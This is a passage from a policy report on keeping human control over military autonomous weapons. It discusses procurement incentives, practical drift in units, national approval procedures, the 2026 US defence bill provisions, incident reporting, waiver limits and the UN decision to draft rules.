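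A company under that pressure needs a large production contract before its cash runs out. It may be unable to wait a year while testers find out how many munitions an operator can supervise, and a high number is a selling point because the buyer needs fewer personnel. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist, argues in *From Blitzkrieg to Blitzscaling* that venture capital's preference for speed and scale is changing military norms. No public evidence links a particular weapon's faults to its investors, so her argument explains the pressure on companies better than it proves harm.

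The U.S. Department of War plans regular meetings with leading private equity and venture capital firms, and wants to offer large production contracts as the main incentive to invest. It has good reasons to seek this investment. The number of main contractors has fallen from 51 after the Cold War to five, and new companies bring competition and develop products at their investors' risk. Established companies also have little reason to finish early when a contract reimburses their costs. Longer contracts could also persuade suppliers to invest in fixing faults, provided the department can still cancel when tests go badly.

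#### People who change sides

Staff move in both directions between the Pentagon and its suppliers. GAO reported in 2021 that 14 large contractors had employed about 1,700 recently departed senior and acquisition officials in 2019. An official who hopes for such a job may go easy on a future employer without being bribed, for example by describing a confusing display as a training problem.

Outright corruption occurs. Darleen Druyun, a senior Air Force buyer, negotiated a job at Boeing while handling a deal for the company's tanker aircraft, and was sentenced to nine months in prison in 2004. US law bars some officials who handled contracts worth over $10 million from taking pay from the contractor for a year, as it did then. Legal moves between government and industry are harder to assess. Simon Luechinger and Christoph Moser (2014), in *The Value of the Revolving Door*, found that companies'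 share prices rose when the Pentagon appointed their former executives. Investors evidently expected the companies to benefit, but the benefit might have come from better understanding as well as from favours.

The defence of these links is that a military short of AI specialists needs people who have built the technology. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives, including people from Palantir, Meta and OpenAI, as part-time lieutenant colonels to advise it. Someone who has trained a recognition model may see at once that a supplier's test used too few civilian vehicles. The prospect of a private job can also make officials stricter. Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) studied lawyers at the US financial regulator and found that those who later joined private law firms had generally enforced the rules more aggressively, apparently to show their skill. A weapons tester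 might be stricter too if companies valued rigour, but a company may prefer to hire someone who helped get its last product approved.

### How daily practice drifts from the written procedure

Rewards can change behaviour so gradually that standards fall without anyone deciding to lower them. Scott Snook, a US Army officer and scholar, called this "practical drift" in *Friendly Fire* (2000), a study of the 1994 helicopter shootdown over northern Iraq. In Snook's account, planners write rules for an operation in which every unit depends on the others. In daily work the units rarely work together, so some rules seem pointless, and each unit adopts shortcuts that suit its own task. The shortcuts work for months or years. When the units suddenly have to depend on one another, each expects the others to be following the original rules.

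In northern Iraq, a written rule barred all aircraft from the zone until fighters had searched it, but Army helicopters had routinely been flying in before the search. The fighter pilots relied on the rule and did not expect friendly helicopters there.

A unit with loitering munitions could drift in the same way. Suppose its orders allow each operator four munitions. On a busy night an operator takes six, destroys more vehicles and receives praise, and after a few months six is normal. Suppose this raises the rate of wrong strikes from one in 2,000 attacks to one in 400. The chance that a unit making 100 attacks sees no wrong strike is still:

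(399/400)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 78%

Most units would conclude from experience that six is safe, but across 50 such units, the average total of wrong strikes would rise from 2.5 to 12.5. Only someone who collected reports from all of them could see the increase.

Near-miss reports are hard to get. An operator who describes a near miss has to explain why they were monitoring six munitions at once, and the commander who forwards the report may lose a tactic that earned the unit its reputation. Many incidents also look too minor to record. Under thresholds the Pentagon set in 2019, its most serious class of accident requires a death, a permanent total disability or at least $2.5 million in damage. A cheap munition that dives at a bus and misses meets none of these conditions, although it reveals the same fault as one that hits.

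Secrecy also keeps units from sharing the reports that people do write. Two units with the same munition may serve in different commands and have no access to each other's files. The public learned of the US Navy's drone-boat accidents from Reuters. Commanders have good reason to classify a weapon's faults to hide them from an enemy, but classification can also hide them from the next unit to use the weapon. Nobody is publicly known to have measured practical drift in units with autonomous weapons, and secrecy would make such a study difficult.

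### When commanders refuse

Commanders have strong reasons of their own to reject a weapon they cannot predict. It might kill their soldiers, reveal their position or ruin a plan, and they would have to answer for it. If they refuse such weapons often enough, bad incentives elsewhere will matter less because the weapons will not be used.

The clearest case is the Royal Air Force's original Brimstone missile, which could search an area by radar after launch and attack an armoured vehicle that nobody had individually selected. The rules of engagement in Afghanistan required a person to control the attack, so the air force could not use the missile there as designed. In 2008 the manufacturer began adding laser guidance to several hundred missiles, which let crews mark each target. The rules for using the missile had changed its design and made it more useful. British forces still used the original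 mode in 2011, when they fired a salvo at a group of armoured vehicles in the Libyan desert, where the risk to civilians was much lower.

US forces have also been cautious. The Army sent three remote-controlled robots with machine guns, called SWORDS, to Iraq in 2007. Troops kept them in fixed positions and are not known to have fired them in combat. Earlier models had moved a few times without a command, though the manufacturer said engineers had fixed the causes before deployment. After Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy jet in 2003, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its permission.

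These cases show that refusals happen, but the conditions made refusing easier. British pilots over Afghanistan faced no serious jamming and could return another day if they were unsure of a target. A Ukrainian commander whose radio links keep failing may have to choose between a partly autonomous drone and no attack at all. The Patriot restriction also came only after the shootdowns, and it protected the military's own pilots. Users have less reason to refuse a weapon that endangers mainly civilians.

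Commanders probably refuse to use weapons more often than the public record suggests, since they have little reason to announce it. But they can refuse a weapon because of a danger only if someone has reported that danger. If 50 units each keep quiet about a near miss with the same munition, the next commander to receive it will see an excellent safety record despite those near misses.

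## What have governments tried or proposed, and how well does it work?

Human control is fragile if it depends on individual commanders refusing weapons they distrust. Several governments have therefore written rules that specify who must approve a new weapon or military AI system. Some of these rules also describe the evidence the approvers should see, but outsiders can rarely check a particular approval.

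### Who signs in other countries

Britain's main rules are in JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which its defence ministry published in November 2024. They cover all AI, from office software to weapons, throughout a system's life. Each major part of the ministry has a Responsible AI Senior Officer who answers for compliance. Project teams must assess ethical risks early, keep the assessment up to date, and gather evidence that the system works safely with the people who will use it. Riskier projects need approval from more senior people.

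If the British army bought a loitering munition, an investigator would at least know which officer was responsible for it. But that officer would work for the organisation that wants the weapon, and an officer who covers dozens of projects will probably read only summaries.

British military lawyers conduct the Article 36 review separately, at the ministry's Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre. The ministry published an outline of their procedure in 2016 but does not publish the reviews, so legislators cannot easily find out how a particular weapon was assessed. They can still challenge the policy. In 2023 a House of Lords committee examined it at length and urged the government to adopt an operational definition of autonomous weapons, which the government declined to do.

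Australia described its "system of control" in a 2019 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva. The paper treats control as a series of layers that begins with the law and a weapon's design, continues through testing, legal review, training and rules of engagement, and ends with an assessment after each attack. This approach matches how armed forces work better than a rule that focuses on one person pressing a button, but it also makes it easier to spread responsibility thinly. An officer who shortens operator training can point to the other layers, and the approach doesn't specify how weak one layer may become before the whole system fails.

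In Sweden, a delegation of lawyers, officers, doctors and weapons engineers carries out the legal review. The government set it up in 1974, three years before Additional Protocol I. Military authorities must notify the delegation early when they study, develop, buy or modify a weapon. If it finds a legal problem, it can urge the authority to change the design, choose another weapon or restrict its use. An engineer on the delegation might notice that testers had told operators when to press the stop button, which a lawyer working alone could miss. But the delegation's task is to judge whether a weapon is lawful, and a lawful weapon can still give its operators too little time to intervene.

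| Country | Who approves or reviews | When | Main evidence | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Project leaders and more senior officials, depending on risk; military lawyers | Throughout the system's life; the legal review before service | Ethical risk assessment, safety evidence, test results | The rules, but not individual reviews |
| Australia | Officials responsible for each layer; defence lawyers | From design to the assessment after an attack; the legal review before service | Design documents, tests, intended use | A general description of the system |
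| Sweden | A government delegation of lawyers, officers, doctors and engineers | Early in a project, and again for modifications | Technical, medical and legal information from the military authority | The rules, but little about individual weapons |

Canada has discussed the subject publicly but has said less about who gives approval. On 3 March 2026, its defence department and SIPRI held an event at the Geneva talks, where Major Paul Owens presented Canada's approach to responsible military AI. SIPRI reports interest at the event in guidance on turning general principles into procurement practices. SIPRI's account includes no details about which officer gives approval, at what stage, or what tests are required. The Canadian and Dutch defence ministries helped fund the study by Goussac and Boulanin that SIPRI presented at the event.

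China and Russia reveal much less. Neither is known to have published a procedure that names who must approve an autonomous weapon and what tests it must pass. In 2018 China told the Geneva talks that a lethal autonomous weapon should be defined by five features, one of which is that nobody can stop it once it has started. A munition with a stop button would fall outside that definition, even if its operators rarely had time to use the button. Russia has long argued that existing law is sufficient. Either country may have strict internal rules, since commanders dislike weapons they cannot predict. But because any such rules are unpublished, they can't be used to support or rebut US officials who argue that fixed standards would handicap their forces against less scrupulous enemies.

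None of these countries has published a case in which its procedure stopped or changed an autonomous weapon, though such cases may be classified. For now, the comparison can only show which arrangements seem well designed, not which ones work.

### The American bills

Congress spent much of 2026 trying to settle by law what the Pentagon had left to policy. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, describes a year of public disagreements between the two. In early June, senators introduced several bills on military AI within a few days:

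- Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons.
- Mark Kelly proposed requirements for human judgment in the use of force by autonomous weapons, in the U.S. Senate's *S. 4682* (2026).
- Adam Schiff's bill in the U.S. Senate covers the design and safety of semi-autonomous weapons as well as autonomous ones. It would therefore reach many weapons that the 2023 directive exempts from senior review.
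- Chris Coons and Jack Reed proposed the text that became the basis of the Senate committee's framework.

The sponsors are all Democrats, but the Republican majority on the Senate Armed Services Committee accepted the Coons-Reed text and large parts of Kelly's into the yearly defence bill. The Arms Control Association reports that the committee's version would require the senior review by law and add testing criteria. It would also ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, though it leaves out Gillibrand's ban on using AI for nuclear targeting. A separate section, from Kelly and the Republican Tom Cotton, would have the Pentagon study whether AI is eroding essential combat skills. That study could help human control, because an operator who can no longer recognise a vehicle without software cannot check the software's output.

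The committee also wanted a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. According to NOTUS, the Pentagon would have to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress and share details of its AI safety tests. This would give legislators much better information than the yearly lists of approvals and waivers they now receive.

The Senate text would require the Pentagon's operational testing office to ensure that weapons work as expected against enemies who adapt. The Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon asked Congress in the same year to cut the office's budget by two-thirds. The requirement would have little effect if the office could not afford to run the tests.

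The House committee took a lighter approach, instructing the Pentagon to update the directive and consider many of the same issues, but leaving most of the content to the department. One House proposal would go further than the directive by requiring guidelines for AI that supports or recommends decisions on the use of force, including target development, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The directive leaves out most such software. The House Armed Services Committee draft also includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, so both chambers' drafts have some form of incident reporting.

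Williams (2026) reported in July that the House had passed its version of the whole bill by 216 votes to 212 (*House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*).

#### The final text of December 2026

The House Armed Services Committee released the 4,110-page final text of the FY2027 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) on 8 December. Smith (2026), in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*, wrote that evening that the two chambers still seemed to disagree on how to pass it. The Senate wanted to combine it with other legislation, including a bill to keep the government funded after that Friday. Neither chamber had passed the final text, so it was not yet law.

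Several sections of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) concern problems that have already weakened human control:

| Section | Subject | Earlier problem |
|---|---|---|
| 113 | Standards for networked autonomous weapons that protect against small drones | Many such weapons are exempt from senior review |
| 154 | Carrying out GAO's recommendations on technical data for the F-35 | The Pentagon relies on contractors to maintain the aircraft |
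| 212 | The testing office's deputy directors, and the availability of its annual reports | The office lost its senior posts, and its reports disappeared from its public website |
| 218 | An alternative testing pathway for designated programmes | Tests often come too late to help designers |
| 226 | Requirements for operational autonomy in uncrewed surface vessels | Drone boats collided and capsized a support boat during Navy tests |

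A section can address a problem without solving it. Section 212, for example, would help outsiders much more if it required the office to publish its reports than if it gave them only to Congress.

Smith's article is mainly about the Space Force and does not cover the Senate's framework for autonomous weapons. The most important thing to check in any text Congress enacts is whether it keeps that framework. If the negotiators replaced the framework with an instruction to update the directive, the Pentagon would again decide what counts as appropriate human judgment.

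### Should the rules be law?

In its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation urged both armed services committees to legislate, objecting that the directive "can be rewritten anytime, with no vote in Congress". This is true, and the order to rewrite the directive within 90 days shows how quickly a rewrite can begin. JSP 936 has the same weakness, because the British defence ministry can revise it without a vote in Parliament.

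Senator Mike Rounds worries about the opposite problem, that AI policy dates quickly. If Congress had fixed a stopping distance for loitering munitions in 2020, it would by now be too long for slow drones and too short for fast ones. But as Smith points out, Congress has passed a defence policy act every year since 1961, so it could correct a legal requirement about as often as the White House now wants the Pentagon to review the directive. The two chambers would still have to agree on the correction, and in December 2026 they had not agreed on how to pass the act.

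A law is also harder to ignore than a directive, but it still has to be enforced. Congress required the Pentagon by law to have a centre for reducing civilian harm, and the department planned to close it anyway. Courts are unlikely to help, because few people could show that a missing test in a secret programme had harmed them. Congress's main means of enforcement is funding, and it could withhold part of a weapon's budget until the programme office delivers its test results. Congress already restrains the Pentagon firmly on matters it cares about. For example, the final 2027 text limits the department's freedom to retire or reduce several types of aircraft.

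It would be best to put the lasting duties in law and let each programme set its own numbers. Congress could require a tested limit on how many autonomous weapons of each type one operator may supervise, require a named officer to approve that limit, and require a new test when the software changes substantially. The programme office would choose the limit and could revise it in a week, which would keep most of the flexibility the Pentagon wants. An office could still choose a lenient limit, but the approving officer's name would be on record and a tester could dispute the choice.

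### Putting control into tenders

Writing requirements for human control into tenders affects a weapon earlier than any of the other proposals. Goussac and Boulanin recommend that states refer explicitly to their laws and commitments on military AI in their procurement rules. They argue that the contract is especially important because it determines what a supplier must deliver and prove, and who is accountable if something fails. *Responsible by Design*, the September 2025 report of the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM), supports the same general idea. The Dutch government launched the commission in 2023, and its members include military, legal and AI experts. The report calls for developers to build in legal and ethical compliance from the start and maintain it throughout a system's life. It applies this principle to the institutions that use AI as well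 as to the technology.

The commission also gathered comments from the defence ministries of Britain, Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea and Spain. That makes its advice more likely to be practical, but the commission cannot require any of them to follow it.

No government has published a comparison of weapons bought with and without testable control requirements. The closest evidence is Britain's Brimstone missile, which the manufacturer redesigned to fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. But the air force had already bought the missile, so the case also shows the drawback of stating the rule late.

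Such requirements could easily become boilerplate. A programme office might paste the same paragraph about responsible AI into every contract, and every bidder might reply "compliant". To prevent this, each principle would need a trial that a munition could fail.

#### Telling suppliers what to expect

Goussac and Boulanin also want states to publish what they expect from suppliers, including acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds, documentation and testing methods. This would help small companies most, because they often cannot afford to redesign a product after learning what a military customer wanted. It would also help buyers, because a good public standard partly makes up for a shortage of staff who know what to ask suppliers.

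Publishing a confidence threshold, the score above which software treats an object as a target, is not enough, because the scores themselves may be inaccurate. Suppose a standard requires a score of at least 95%, and software identifies 1,000 objects as tanks with exactly that score. If the scores are accurate, about 950 of the objects are tanks. If only 700 are, an operator who trusts the scores will expect 50 mistakes and get 300, even though the software still meets the threshold. A useful standard would also require testers to compare the scores with what the objects turned out to be, in fog and among civilian vehicles as well as on a clear day.

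Publishing exact thresholds could help an enemy design decoys that score well. A government can avoid most of this risk by publishing the test method and the kinds of evidence it wants, while keeping the figures for each weapon in a classified contract. Critics could then judge whether the method makes sense, though not whether a particular munition passed.

### Independent tests and named officers

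Britain has used both remedies. On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, a type of assurance case. Its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared the safety case for the defence ministry, and QinetiQ had acted as independent adviser.

In 2009 Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior lawyer who led the official review, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He found that BAE had left about 40% of the hazards unresolved when it presented its work as finished, and that QinetiQ had failed to challenge it properly. Many of those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. The thick file and the independent adviser's work had added to people's confidence, but neither examined the danger that killed the crew.

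The ministry responded by creating the Military Aviation Authority, a regulator separate from the units that fly, and by naming senior officers as "duty holders". Each is personally accountable for the safety of particular aircraft and can ground them. This seems a better model for autonomous weapons than a responsible AI officer who covers a whole organisation. A duty holder for one munition could learn how it behaves at dusk, and would have the authority to stop flights if a new software version changed that behaviour.

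The model also has limits. Without staff, test data and enough time in the job, a named officer just takes the blame for decisions that others have already made. Personal liability can make officers more cautious, but it can also lead them to demand more signatures from subordinates. Most aviation safety rules protect crews and people under the flight path. An army would have to extend the duty explicitly to civilians near a target, because nobody in the unit is hurt if a munition hits those civilians by mistake.

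Independent testers are used because the organisation that wants a weapon often produces the evidence for approving it. The Nimrod case suggests judging their independence by whether someone outside the programme can choose some of the tests, run them without the manufacturer's help, and publish or formally report a failure. Testers who can only comment on results the company supplies may do little more than QinetiQ did.

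### Would an incident database find the faults?

An incident database could reveal a problem that no single unit can see. In the earlier example of 50 units, going from four munitions per operator to six raised the average number of wrong strikes from 2.5 to 12.5. An analyst with reports from all 50 units might set an alarm for seven wrong strikes. If these are independent events, their number roughly follows the Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare events occur. The chance of the alarm is then:

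| Situation | Average number of reports | Chance of at least seven |
|---|---|---|
| Four munitions per operator, all wrong strikes reported | 2.5 | 1% |
| Six munitions per operator, all wrong strikes reported | 12.5 | 97% |
| Six munitions per operator, one wrong strike in three reported | 4.2 | 13% |

If units report all their wrong strikes, the alarm almost always goes off when it should and rarely goes off by mistake. If they report only a third, it usually fails to go off. Commanders might then cite the lack of an alarm from the database as proof that the munition was safe, which would be worse than having no database.

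Civil aviation offers good evidence that reporting can work. NASA, which does not license pilots, has collected confidential accounts of mistakes and near misses from American pilots and controllers since 1976 on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Pilots have a reason to report because the FAA generally does not penalise them for unintentional violations they report within ten days, except in cases involving accidents or crimes.

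A military version would need similar protection for an operator who admits to watching six munitions instead of four. It could not offer immunity for a suspected war crime, so a crew that had hit civilians might still stay silent. Automatic logs would help in those cases because they do not depend on anyone being willing to report. The database should also record how many attacks each unit made, because otherwise a busy unit will look more dangerous than a careless one that seldom fights.

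Secrecy also limits who learns about a fault. If Congress receives the reports but other units do not, legislators may know about it before the next crew to use the munition does. Or crews may receive technical bulletins while Congress gets only yearly totals.

Some researchers focus on daily habits rather than formal rules. AutoPractices, a project at the University of Southern Denmark, has produced a "Map of Practices" for keeping people in control of military AI. Such a guide might slow the drift from written procedures, but only if someone compares it with what crews do when they are busy. A unit that only completes a yearly checklist of the recommended practices would not learn what shortcuts its crews take.

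### Limits on waivers

Every procedure needs an exception for emergencies, but the exception could become the normal route. The law requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of each waiver of the senior review, but does not limit how long a waiver may last.

An expiry date is the obvious addition to waivers for weapons that choose their own targets. The White House has already accepted the principle in NSPM-11, which limits exceptions for uncooperative suppliers to one year. The limit for these weapons could reasonably be shorter.

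Expiry dates alone often have little effect. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. Jimmy Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, and presidents have renewed it every year for more than four decades. Busy officials will probably renew a waiver too if doing so takes one signature.

Renewal should therefore require evidence that was not available when the emergency began. Suppose the army receives a 90-day waiver for the search mode of its loitering munition and uses the mode in 20 attacks a day, or 1,800 in total. The surviving records, though incomplete, could show how often the munition searched outside its area or struck something other than the intended tank model. An official who wanted to renew the waiver would have to explain those results.

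A limit would also need to cover the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board, which can waive departmental rules under a different authority. Otherwise the service could let one waiver expire and ask the Board for the same exception.

### The UN decision to draft rules

On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to draw up the text. The governments did not decide whether the text will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

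The talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members, who include the United States, China, Russia and Israel, decide by consensus. Any rules they adopt are therefore likely to apply to the countries that matter most, but each of those countries can weaken the rules during negotiations.

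International rules can set requirements for a weapon's design. The same convention's rules on mines, revised in 1996, cover anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance. No more than 10% of these mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each must also have a backup that deactivates it, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days. Buyers can write those limits into contracts, and testers can reject mines that don't meet them. Many manufacturers meet the second requirement with a battery that runs down, which limits the danger without an operator or a radio link.

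Negotiators could write similar rules for autonomous weapons. They might require every weapon to stop searching after a set time, with a maximum failure rate, or require states to complete a legal review before buying one. They could also require exporters to tell buyers which terrain, operators and software version their tests covered. Goussac and Boulanin recommend making procurement an explicit part of international discussions, because each country is working out on its own how to buy military AI responsibly, without shared terms or lessons.

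Other parts of human control would be very hard to regulate by treaty. A single stopping distance could not suit both a ship's missile defences and a slow drone over a desert, and negotiators could not foresee staff shortages, such as a night when half a unit's operators are ill. Verifying compliance would be even harder. An inspector can count missiles or cut open a mine, but an army could show one version of its software and install another the next day. Few states would let foreigners examine the recognition software of a weapon in service, so other governments would have to rely on each country's own reports, as they largely do under the mine rules.

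A nonbinding text could still influence buyers if it contained requirements they could test, while a binding treaty that required only "appropriate" human involvement might change very little, because most governments already claim to provide it.

The timing also limits what the new rules can achieve. The experts' two years end in late 2028, and countries would then need time to adopt the text and change their own laws. Armies will sign contracts for many thousands of autonomous weapons before then. The mine rules let states delay compliance by up to nine years for mines they had already produced, and a similar concession would keep today's munitions in service well into the 2030s. A government that wants to avoid an expensive refit could write the likely requirements into the contracts it signs now, such as a limit on how long a weapon can search and a record of each attack.
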